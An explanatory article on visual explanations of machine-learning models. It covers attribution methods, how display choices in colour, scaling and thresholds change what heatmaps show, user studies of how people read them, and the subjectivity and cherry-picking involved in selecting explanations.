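# The limits of visual explanations of machine-learning models: subjective reading and disagreement between methods

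## What a visual explanation is and how one is made

A visual explanation is a picture meant to show how a machine-learning model works or why it gave a particular output. The best-known kind is the heatmap. For example, when an image classifier labels a photograph "dog", a program colours the pixels that counted most towards that label. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) defines explaining a prediction as presenting "textual or visual artifacts" that help a person see how the parts of an input relate to the model's output.

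People want such pictures for practical reasons. Developers use them for debugging. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) drew the first two layers of an earlier image classifier, noticed gaps and artefacts, and redesigned those layers. In medicine, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests that a heatmap could show a doctor which part of a scan led to a recommendation. Auditors hope to use the pictures to expose bias or satisfy regulators, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) lists both uses. Researchers who study model internals want to know what individual components have learned.

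The main methods date from 2013 to 2017, and their inventors tried them mostly on image classifiers that are long out of date. But the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) still builds its account of the field around these methods.

### The model and its parts

A model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write a neural network as a stack of simple operations:

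$$f(x) = W^m h(W^{m-1} h(\dots h(W^1 x + b^1)\dots) + b^{m-1}) + b^m$$

Here $x$ is the input, for instance all the pixel values of a photograph. A layer multiplies its input by weights $W$, adds constants $b$ and applies the function $h$. This function is usually the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A unit is one component inside the network, such as a single neuron, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. In a convolutional network, the standard image classifier of the 2010s, a layer slides small filters across the whole image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel or feature map, which also counts as a unit.

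The stack outputs one number per class, called the class score. A final step called softmax usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. It matters whether an explanation starts from the scores or the probabilities, because the probability of "dog" can rise when only the score of "cat" has fallen. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used raw scores to make synthetic pictures of each class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

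The gradient of a class score is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value. Each slope is the change in the score divided by a very small change in that pixel value, with all other pixel values held fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list in a single backward pass through the layers.

### One heatmap from start to finish

The saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues is one of the simplest heatmaps, and it illustrates the five parts of any visual explanation: the trained model, the quantity computed from it, the method's settings, the display choices and the reader's conclusion. Errors can arise in any of them.

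Their model was a convolutional network trained to recognise 1,000 classes using 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled images. A flawed model can produce odd pictures even when the explanation method works correctly. Wang and colleagues cite a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An accurate heatmap of that classifier would highlight the snow, and a viewer might well think the heatmap was wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that they could think of no empirical test that could distinguish a faulty model from a faulty explanation method.

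The next step is to compute the quantity, in this case the gradient of the highest class score with respect to the input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that Zeiler and Fergus used, has 150,528 values and therefore 150,528 slopes. Each slope is an attribution, a number given to one input feature for its part in one output. But a slope can be the wrong quantity. Sundararajan and colleagues give a toy model with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, even though only the input could have raised the output.

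The plain gradient needs few settings. Simonyan and colleagues chose which class to explain and averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image. Other methods need more settings. The baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of features, often matters most. With a black image as the baseline, some methods give every black pixel an attribution of zero, so the map for a picture of a black dog leaves out the dog.

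Display choices determine how the numbers become colours. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the sign of each slope, kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, and drew the result as brightness. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) warn in *SmoothGrad* that a few extreme pixels can leave the rest of such a map almost black, and they cap the highest values to prevent this.

A viewer who sees a bright patch over the dog's face concludes that the model recognised the dog by its face. The patch shows only that small changes to those pixel values would move the "dog" score more than equally small changes elsewhere. The viewer probably goes further because a person would recognise a dog that way. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes, and its plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person.

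### Three families of picture

Heatmaps of attributions are the largest family of visual explanations. Each one shows the attributions for one input and one output, and for image models it is usually called a saliency map. Attributions can also be shown by colouring the words of a text or by drawing a bar chart for the columns of a table.

A different family shows what a unit responds to, with no particular photograph to explain. One way is to search a dataset for the images that activate the unit most strongly; Zeiler and Fergus printed the top nine image patches for each channel they examined. Another is to make an image from nothing, which is feature visualisation. Simonyan and colleagues did this for whole classes by solving

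$$\arg\max_{I}\; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

where $S_c(I)$ is the score of class $c$ for image $I$ and the second term penalises extreme pixel values. The procedure resembles training turned around: the weights stay fixed, and the pixels change step by step until the score is high.

Embedding plots are the remaining family. One layer of Simonyan and colleagues' network has 4,096 units, so at that layer each photograph corresponds to a list of 4,096 activations, or a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Since nobody can look at that space directly, an algorithm such as principal component analysis or t-SNE assigns each point a position on a flat page while preserving some of the original structure. The reader then looks for clusters in the resulting scatter plot. The same five steps apply, but the computed quantity is a set of coordinates.

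### How the attribution methods compute their numbers

Nine methods produce most of the heatmaps in the literature. In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the output being explained, usually the score or probability of one class, $x_i$ is one input feature, and $\phi_i$ is that feature's attribution.

The gradient itself is the starting point:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

It measures how fast the score changes as the feature changes. Gradient times input multiplies that slope by the feature's value:

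$$\phi_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The idea of multiplying the gradient by the input comes from linear models, where a weight times a feature's value is exactly what the feature adds to the total. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value 0 in an image, this method can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the model depends on the ball.

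Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the input and multiplies the average by the distance the feature travelled:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(t)\, dt$$

Here $g_i(t)$ is the slope of the output for feature $i$ at the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the input. In the toy model, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path.

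SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input, each with a little random noise $\epsilon$ added:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \epsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues preferred noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 copies. Sarpong and Commey use a variant of the formula that takes the absolute value of each slope before averaging, so positive and negative slopes don't cancel. They note that the result is then not the gradient of any smoothed version of the model.

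Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, altered the rule at each ReLU. Write $z$ for the number that entered the ReLU on the way forward and $R^{\text{above}}$ for the signal that arrives from the layer above on the way back:

$$R^{\text{below}} = \mathbf{1}[z > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{\text{above}} > 0]\;R^{\text{above}}$$

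The signal passes only if both numbers are positive. Ordinary backpropagation tests only $z$. The extra test produces crisp pictures, but the signal that reaches the pixels is no longer a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge. Wang and colleagues add that the method cannot identify features that count against the output.

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the channels $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, weight each one by its average slope, add them together and keep the positive part:

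$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in a channel. The map $L$ is only as detailed as the layer. For VGG, a widely used classifier of the time, the layer is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The soft glow of a typical Grad-CAM picture comes from stretching that small grid over the photograph.

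The other three methods need no gradients. They feed altered inputs to the model and record what comes out. Occlusion is the most direct of them. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and noted the probability of the correct class at each position. As an attribution for the covered region $r$, that becomes

$$\phi_r = f(x) - f(x_{r \to \text{grey}})$$

or the drop in the output when grey hides the region. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability that was left, so the important regions in their maps are the low values.

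LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, cuts the image into super-pixels, meaning connected patches of similar pixels. It greys out random selections of patches, collects the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them:

$$\min_{w} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2$$

Each $z$ is an altered image, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches were kept, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to images closer to the original. The attribution of a patch is its fitted weight in $w$, and a cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, no choice of patches will explain it.

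Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it jointly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat features as the players and call the result SHAP:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. If the features are revealed one at a time, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is the change in expected output when $i$ is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given $v$, Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy three conditions they consider desirable, including that the attributions and the starting value sum to the model's output. An exact calculation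 must cover $2^d$ subsets, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Programs therefore estimate the values from a sample, and for images they usually treat patches as the features.

| Method | What it takes from the model | Main settings | Detail of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One backward pass | Class | Fine, per pixel |
| Gradient times input | One backward pass | Class | Fine, per pixel |
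| Integrated Gradients | Gradients at many points on a path | Baseline, number of points | Fine, per pixel |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients for many noisy copies | Noise level, number of copies | Fine, per pixel |
| Guided Backpropagation | One backward pass with a changed ReLU rule | Class or unit | Fine, per pixel |
| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients at one layer | Class, layer | Coarse, one value per grid cell |
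| Occlusion | Outputs only | Size, colour and step of the square | Coarse, limited by the square |
| LIME | Outputs only | Patches, number of samples, weighting | Coarse, one value per patch |
| SHAP (sampled) | Outputs only | Meaning of "absent", number of samples | One value per feature, usually coarse for images |

One photograph and one model can yield nine different heatmaps, depending on the formula used. Disagreement is a difference between the explanations that two methods give for the same output of the same model. Instability is a change in a single method's explanation when someone reruns it or alters the input slightly. LIME and SmoothGrad draw random samples, so their explanations can change between runs. The plain gradient involves no randomness, but it can still be unstable because the slopes of a ReLU network may change abruptly between two images that look identical to a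 person.

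## How colour, scale and threshold change what a heatmap shows

The same attributions can be drawn as many different heatmaps, and display choices affect which regions a viewer notices. This effect is easiest to see when only those choices vary.

### From number to colour

The rule that converts an attribution into a position on a colour scale is a transfer function. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, use a simple one with two cut-off points, $p_0$ and $p_1$:

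$$T(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \le p_0 \\ \dfrac{a - p_0}{p_1 - p_0} & \text{if } p_0 < a \le p_1 \\ 1 & \text{if } a > p_1 \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the attribution and $T(a)$ is its position on a scale from 0 to 1. If the two cut-off points coincide, the result is a binary mask, which either shows or hides each pixel.

A colour map then gives each position a colour. A sequential map runs in one direction, for instance from white to dark red. A diverging map has a neutral colour in the middle, often white, with blue on one side and red on the other, so it suits numbers that can be negative.

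Suppose an image has four regions, A to D, with attributions of −0.8, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0. Region D counts most towards the class, region A counts strongly against it, and region B hardly matters. The table gives each region's position on the colour scale under six common rules.

| Display rule | A (−0.8) | B (0.1) | C (0.4) | D (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Positive values only | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
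| Min-max scaling | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Symmetric scaling, with zero at 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Absolute value, capped at 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive values only, mask at 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Showing absolute values makes A the second most prominent region but hides the fact that it counts against the class. Showing only positive values removes A from the map. Min-max scaling, which sends the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1, puts the nearly irrelevant B halfway up the scale. On a white-to-red map, B would be solid pink, while A, the second-strongest influence in the image, would be white.

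On a diverging map, min-max scaling causes a different error. Zero now falls at 0.44 instead of 0.5, so pixels with no attribution turn faintly blue. *Visualizing Results*, a documentation page for the open-source attribution library Zennit, shows this with values from −0.5 to 1.0, which make the map look mostly negative, and recommends symmetric scaling for signed attributions. But the library's default is min-max scaling with a blue-white-red map, the combination that causes this error.

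### Keeping or dropping the sign

No single rule for handling the sign of a gradient works for every dataset. Smilkov and colleagues point out that in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digits are always white, so a positive gradient is evidence for the class. In photographs, a dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones, although both are equally good evidence for "ball". They got clearer heatmaps for photographs by dropping the sign. This reasoning applies to plain gradients. In Integrated Gradients, a negative attribution means that the feature lowered the output, and dropping the sign loses this information.

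Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* that the maps of two very different networks can look alike if they don't distinguish positive from negative attributions. Whether a map shows this distinction can also change the result of the randomisation test, which checks whether a map changes when researchers scramble the model's weights. The team found that negative attributions often sit right beside positive ones along the same edge, where they only add clutter. Occasionally, though, a whole object counts against the class, and a viewer ought to see that. They advise showing experts both signs at first and hiding the negative ones only if they prove redundant.

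Each pixel in a colour photograph has three attributions, one per colour channel, and the heatmap also depends on how they are combined. Captum, an attribution library from Meta, adds the three and then takes the absolute value, so a pixel with attributions of 0.5, −0.5 and 0 gets a value of 0 and appears blank. The example code in Zennit takes absolute values before adding, so the same pixel gets a value of 1 and appears bright.

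### Scale and clipping

Most programs scale each map by its own values. If all four attributions in the example were a thousand times smaller, from −0.0008 to 0.001, dividing by the largest would give the same picture. A viewer could not tell a model that responds strongly to the image from one that barely responds to it. Captum warns the user only if the number it divides by is below 0.00001, a hundredth of the 0.001 in this example. It leaves the colour bar off by default, and switching it on does not help because the bar shows the rescaled numbers.

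*Feature Accentuation* (2024) uses photographs of bananas to illustrate the problem with scaling each heatmap by its own values. If bananas fill the image, attributions are high everywhere and scaling mutes them. If there are no bananas, scaling amplifies the trivial values that remain, so the two maps can look similar. The paper proposes scaling every map by values from a large set of natural images, so that a map can come out bright all over or entirely blank.

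Scaling by the largest value also lets a few extreme pixels darken the rest of a map. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues measured this effect in an Integrated Gradients map for the label "fireboat" on a photograph, using GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. With linear scaling, the visible part of the map was roughly the 500 pixels with the highest attribution, out of about a million, and they held only 7.7 per cent of the total. Across 63 images and three attribution methods, about 150,000 pixels would have to be visible to cover 80 per cent of the attribution.

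The usual remedy is clipping, which gives every value above some limit the top colour. In the fireboat map, the weakest of the pixels needed to cover three quarters of the attribution had about one twenty-fifth of the maximum value. On a screen with brightness levels from 0 to 255, that is level 10, which looks black. Clipping at the 99th percentile raised the weakest of these pixels to about level 50, which is visible, but it also made the top 1 per cent of pixels all look equally important.

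Five ophthalmologists then compared drawings of the same attributions for a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina, with two of them judging each image. Over 87 images, they preferred the unclipped map to a heavily clipped one by about two to one. The unclipped map more often missed important signs of disease, while the clipped one more often highlighted irrelevant areas. Over 51 other pairs of drawings, they preferred outlines around the important regions to the clipped map, again by about two to one, even though the outlines missed more. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how accurately doctors diagnose with each drawing would have been better. A map tuned to please experts may also hide cases in which the model reaches its prediction differently than they would.

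### Thresholds, smoothing and overlays

A threshold hides everything below a chosen value, and a small change in it can remove a whole region. In the four-region example with positive values only, a mask at 0.3 shows C and D, but raising it to 0.5 leaves only D. Google Cloud's *Configure feature-based visualization settings* gives sample settings for Integrated Gradients that exclude attributions below the 70th percentile and above the 99.9th. For XRAI, which scores whole regions, the page recommends starting with no clipping and uses a different colour map. Two maps from the same service can therefore look different for reasons unrelated to the model.

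Smoothing makes a map easier to read but can also make it look more precise than it is. *Winsor-CAM* (2025) compares ways of enlarging the coarse grid of a Grad-CAM map on DenseNet121, a convolutional classifier. Bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells, produces smooth, coherent shapes. Leaving the cells as blocks stays closer to what the network computed but is harder to read. Neither contains more information than the other. *Visualization Methods*, part of the documentation for the TruLens explanation library, lists a visualiser that by default blurs the attributions, applies a threshold and keeps only positive values.

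An overlay places the heatmap on top of the photograph so that the viewer can match the two. Captum can draw a half-transparent heatmap over a grey copy of the image. Because the colours of the two layers mix, equal attributions look different over a dark coat and a bright sky. Another option is to multiply the photograph by the scaled attributions. Smilkov and colleagues warn that the result can contain sharp edges that come only from the photograph, and a viewer may think the model found them.

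Defaults matter because many users never change them. For the four regions above, Captum's defaults would make A the second most prominent region, Google Cloud's positive-only default would leave A out, and Zennit's defaults would colour A deep blue and B pure white.

### An experiment with masks, contours and heatmaps

Zhao, Li and Berger tested how much the way an explanation is drawn affects which explanations people accept. They applied Grad-CAM to ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, using photographs in which annotators had traced the object. The participants were 49 people recruited through an online service and 41 college students. One group of 30 saw binary masks, another saw contour lines joining points of equal attribution, and the last saw heatmaps.

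Each participant completed 60 trials. Each trial showed a photograph and nine panels with the same saliency map drawn in different ways, for example as masks with nine different thresholds. Participants selected every panel they thought captured the object well. They were instructed to consider whether the highlighted area covered most of the object, stayed mostly within it and included its most characteristic parts. The main measure was the number of panels selected, from zero to nine.

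The researchers deliberately chose three kinds of imperfect map, with 20 of each kind per person. Some maps overshot the object, covering at least 75 per cent of it, but the object filled at most a quarter of the highlighted area. Others undershot it, with the highlighted area mostly inside the object but covering at most a quarter of it. The rest partly overlapped the object. As an overall score, the researchers used intersection over union, which is the area shared by the map and the object divided by the total area they cover.

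Display type had no significant effect on its own, but it interacted with overlap, measured as intersection over union (p = 0.0009). When a map barely touched the object, people rejected it however it was drawn. Each extra 0.1 of overlap went with about 0.85 more accepted panels for contours and 0.80 for heatmaps, but only 0.44 for masks. For example, with one map of a polar bear, a participant who saw heatmaps accepted six panels and apparently tolerated the dim area at the bear's waist, whereas a participant who saw masks, in which the waist was missing, accepted three.

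People also accepted more panels for maps that overshot (3.59 on average) than for maps that undershot (2.41). They preferred high thresholds for maps that overshot, since these shrink the visible patch, and low thresholds for maps that undershot. A designer who knows where the object is can therefore pick a threshold that makes a poor map look well aligned.

The study did not test whether any map was faithful to the model. Participants judged how well a map matched an object, even though some maps explained labels other than the object's correct one. By that standard, they would have rejected a map that accurately showed the husky classifier relying on snow. The results also come from lay people's judgements of ambiguous, low-resolution maps, so they provide little evidence about experts or clear cases.

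### Colour maps

A more recent experiment, reported in *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), varied only the colours. The 455 participants looked at heatmaps and judged whether an image classifier's prediction was correct. The colour maps were blue-white-red, Coolwarm (a softer blue-to-red map) and Cividis, which is optimised for people with colour vision deficiency. Each participant saw all three colour maps on heatmaps from one method: Grad-CAM, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer.

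Average accuracy was 51.4 per cent, close to guessing, while average confidence was 73 per cent. The 78 participants who reported a visual impairment, most of them colour blindness, were as accurate as the others but felt less confident and found the task harder. Cividis did not close these gaps. The two groups also differed in how efficient they found the explanations, and this difference was larger with Cividis (an effect size of 0.52) than with blue-white-red (0.25), and largest with Coolwarm (0.69). One possible reason Cividis did not help is that it runs from dark blue to yellow with no neutral middle, so zero is hard to find.

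Labarta and colleagues conclude that colour affects the experience of reading a map but not performance. The evidence that it doesn't affect performance is weak. When almost everyone is guessing, the choice of colour map can do little to help or harm. The tabulated tests also compare people with and without impairments under each colour map, rather than comparing the colour maps with each other.

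Colour also affects how models read images. *Mutual Colormap Dependence* (2026) tests vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, on biomedical images made by colouring grids of measured intensities. The models were prompted to ignore the colour map, but on 64 chest radiographs every model's answers still depended on it. A saliency map shows attributions rather than measurements, but it is also a coloured grid of numbers, so a model that reads one may well have the same weakness.

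### Bars, dots and curves

Explanations of tabular data avoid some of these problems by using bars, whose length shows a number more clearly than a colour does. The usual picture for one prediction is the SHAP waterfall plot, which starts at the model's average prediction and adds one bar per feature. Each bar begins where the previous one ended, and the last reaches the model's prediction for that case. A force plot combines the same numbers into a single bar.

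Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, surveyed 818 people, mostly non-experts, about a loan model that favoured men. When comparing existing displays, they kept the features' order and contributions the same. Average trust in the model was 52.0 points with waterfall plots and 45.8 with force plots. Display type had a significant effect across the six displays they compared, but they do not report a separate test for this pair.

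Firmer evidence comes from a controlled follow-up in which two groups saw the same biased model through two versions of one display. The busier version, which showed extra curves when the user pointed at a feature, made people see slightly less bias and trust the model slightly more (an effect size of 0.20), but hardly changed their understanding. The curves also added information, so the versions differed in more than how they were drawn.

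Those curves are closely related to the partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average output changes as one feature varies. Kaufman and colleagues used the version for a single case, in which the reader judges a feature's importance by how far its curve rises and falls. Participants understood these curves much less well than bars, and printing the numbers helped considerably. Giving each panel its own vertical axis has the same effect as scaling each heatmap separately, because a feature that moves the output by 0.01 can look as influential as one that moves it by 0.5.

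A SHAP beeswarm plot summarises attributions across a whole dataset. Each dot is one case, its horizontal position shows the attribution, and its colour shows the feature's value. *InstaSHAP* (2025) objects that colour conveys feature values poorly and that the plot reuses the red and blue that stand for positive and negative attributions elsewhere. It suggests removing the colour or plotting attribution against feature value directly.

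Even experienced users can find visual explanations hard to read. In the user study for *FINCH* (2025), a tool that draws curves for combinations of features, all the participants had extensive machine-learning experience and knew SHAP well. They all struggled with the display of feature interactions, and only three eventually felt they understood it.

### Would fixed standards solve the problem?

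The field could agree on a standard that requires every heatmap to use signed values, symmetric scaling, a stated clipping limit and a colour bar in the original units. The four regions would then look the same in every program, and readers could tell a map with tiny values from one with large values. These changes would take little effort. Even without a common standard, authors could publish their display settings with each picture. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues ask for this kind of openness.

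But no fixed setting suits every image. The ophthalmologists' complaints show that one clipping limit hides signs of disease and another highlights irrelevant tissue. Designers can instead let readers adjust the picture. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 people mock-up explanations of a bird classifier, some with a slider that controlled how much was visible. Half said the slider made the explanations less overwhelming. But participants did not rate their understanding of the model significantly higher, and the researchers still recommend choosing the default view carefully. A slider also lets readers stop at the setting that confirms what they already believed.

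Heatmaps from different methods can share a colour scale and still show values in different units. A plain gradient is a slope, whereas Integrated Gradients divides a total change in the score among the pixels. A value of 0.4 therefore means something different in each, and showing it in the same shade of red would wrongly suggest that the two are comparable.

A standard for colour, scale and threshold would not correct the attributions themselves or settle what a viewer should conclude from them. For example, if the attribution method compares the image with a black baseline, even a perfectly drawn heatmap can leave out a black dog.

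## What is subjective in a visual explanation

People call visual explanations subjective for three different reasons. Two readers can look at the same heatmap and come away with different beliefs about the model (reading). An analyst decides which method, settings and examples those readers see (selection). And what any explanation shows depends on the particular question about the model that it answers (question-dependence).

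People's expectations affect how they read visual explanations and which ones they select, which can make their conclusions less reliable. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, cites studies in which people's ratings of the same explanation varied with the task and with the rater's cultural background. According to *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou), most developers who get several conflicting explanations choose between them by rules of thumb such as personal preference.

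A map's dependence on the question asked is harmless in itself. A gradient map shows the effect of small changes to pixels and an occlusion map shows the effect of hiding whole regions, so both can be correct and look nothing alike. Wanniarachchi, Cook and colleagues, in *Visual Explanations of the Explainers*, conclude that methods are bound to disagree because each one addresses a different aspect of the model. But two analysts who use the same question, method and settings should get the same map, apart from differences due to random sampling, whatever they believe about the model.

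A visual explanation becomes subjective when its caption doesn't state the question it answers, because readers then supply their own, usually "what did the model look at?". It also becomes subjective when an analyst chooses the question after seeing the answers, which is a form of selection.

### Judging a map by eye

The easiest way to check a heatmap is to look at it and see whether it makes sense. The argument against relying on this has two premises and a conclusion:

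1. A reader can compare the map only with the reader's own idea of what matters in the image.
2. The model may rely on something else.
3. So a map that looks right is not thereby faithful.

The premise about readers holds for anyone who has only the photograph and the map, because neither gives an independent record of what the network computed. Expertise doesn't help much, because an ophthalmologist knows which signs of disease matter to a doctor, but the network may use others. The premise about models requires only that a network can rely on signs a person wouldn't use, and the husky classifier that relied on snow shows that it can. It follows only that a reader can't tell from plausibility alone which maps are faithful, though most plausible maps may well be.

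A hypothetical classifier was trained on photographs that always showed cows on grass and never showed any other animal there. It learned to answer "cow" whenever the lower half of the image is green. An analyst explains one of its predictions with a method that mostly traces outlines. The cow has sharp outlines and the pasture is blurred, so the heatmap highlights the cow. A reader who expects a cow detector wrongly accepts the heatmap as accurate and the model as sound. Testing the model on a photograph of a cow on a beach would expose the mistake.

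Dembinsky and colleagues set out the possibilities for a bird classifier:

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | Map highlights the bird | Map highlights something else |
| Flawed model | Map highlights something else | Map highlights the bird |

They say that a reader who relies on visual plausibility reaches the right conclusion only in the top-left case. That is slightly harsh, because a reader who sees a bright background and blames the model would also be right in the bottom-left case. But the same reader would also blame a sound model with a bad map, and can't tell these cases apart from the picture.

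A good objection is that looking at a map is informative when the reader already knows what the model uses. Suppose a researcher trains a classifier on images whose labels depend only on a small coloured square in one corner, then confirms that removing the square changes the output. A faithful map must then highlight the square. If it highlights a dog's face instead, anyone who knows this can immediately reject it. The premise about readers does not apply here, because this reader's idea of what matters comes from knowledge of the model.

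The objection is valid but limited. A method that finds a coloured square may still miss a diffuse cue such as texture, and people mostly want explanations of models whose cues nobody knows yet.

Looking at visual explanations is also a good source of ideas, as it was for Zeiler and Fergus when they redesigned an earlier classifier. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) accept intuition as a starting point for research but object to relying on it too heavily, which they argue has in some cases already produced "illusory progress and misleading conclusions".

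### Two honest analysts

Imagine two analysts, Mira and Tom, studying a classifier that labelled a photograph "cow". They run the same six methods and get the same six maps. Three highlight the cow's head, two highlight the grass, and one shows only scattered dots.

Mira expects the network to have learned what cows look like, so she decides that the grass and the dots are artefacts and publishes the cleanest map of the head. Tom has read about the husky classifier and suspects that the network relies on the background, so he decides that the head maps only trace outlines and publishes a grass map. Each map is an output of a respected method, and neither analyst has lied, but their papers give opposite impressions of the same model.

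Both of them used an expectation to decide which methods had worked, then treated the remaining map as evidence for that expectation. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that developers who evaluate their own systems are prone to this confirmation bias. Wanniarachchi and colleagues worry about the same bias in researchers who choose methods that affirm what they already believe.

A little arithmetic shows how much room six methods give. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of highlighting the head for reasons that have nothing to do with the model's decision. If the methods err independently, the chance that at least one does so is

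$$1 - 0.7^6 \approx 0.88$$

Mira would therefore probably find a map she liked even if the head played no part. Several real methods use the same gradient, so their errors aren't independent, which lowers that probability. Mira can also choose her settings and photographs, which raises it again. If Mira and Tom had each printed all six maps, their readers would have seen that the methods did not settle the question.

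### Selective reporting and opposed interests

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) define selective reporting precisely in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In their fictional example, a lender tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income and two more years of work. Another valid explanation was that she would have got the loan if she were a man. The lender had stated a preference for explanations that change fewer features, which favours the one about gender because it changes only one.

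Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the models considered and $\mathcal{A}$ the explanation methods, with each random seed counted separately. For an applicant $x$, the available explanations are

$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \{A_f(x) : f \in \mathcal{F},\ A \in \mathcal{A}\}$$

The provider ranks the available explanations by some rule, such as "fewest changes first". A reported explanation $e$ is cherry-picked if $\mathrm{rank}_x(e) > 1$, meaning that another available explanation does better under the provider's own rule. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so an honest analyst can cherry-pick too. It does require a ranking rule, and heatmaps have no agreed equivalent of "fewest changes". For most published heatmaps, nobody could tell whether the map was cherry-picked until the author stated the rule for ranking the candidates.

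Whether an outsider can detect cherry-picking depends on how much access they have. Hinns and colleagues tested this with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on census records. Their simulated provider avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the full code, the seeds and the stated rule can rerun everything. Ten cases were enough to expose a mismatch when the stated rule was to make the smallest overall change. When the rule was to change the fewest features, the first ten cases showed no violations, but a check of 100 found eight.

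Ordinary randomness can hide the selection from an auditor with partial access. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs, each with one run that banned the sensitive features and one that did not. In 25 pairs, the run with the ban needed fewer changes on average, although one would expect it to need more. An auditor who sees only the explanations has almost no chance of detecting the selection in practice.

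These numbers come mainly from one counterfactual generator, whose results vary a good deal between runs because it stops at the first valid answer it finds. Another of their points is logical and also applies to heatmaps: reproducing a published result shows that the procedure can yield it, but not how many other results the author left out.

Who selects the explanation also matters. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative contexts from adversarial ones. Developers debugging their own model all want the most informative explanation, whereas a bank and a rejected applicant want different things. They argue that a complicated model has no unique "true internal reason" for a decision, so different methods and settings yield different but defensible explanations. The bank chooses among these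 explanations and has an incentive to choose one the applicant can't contest. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

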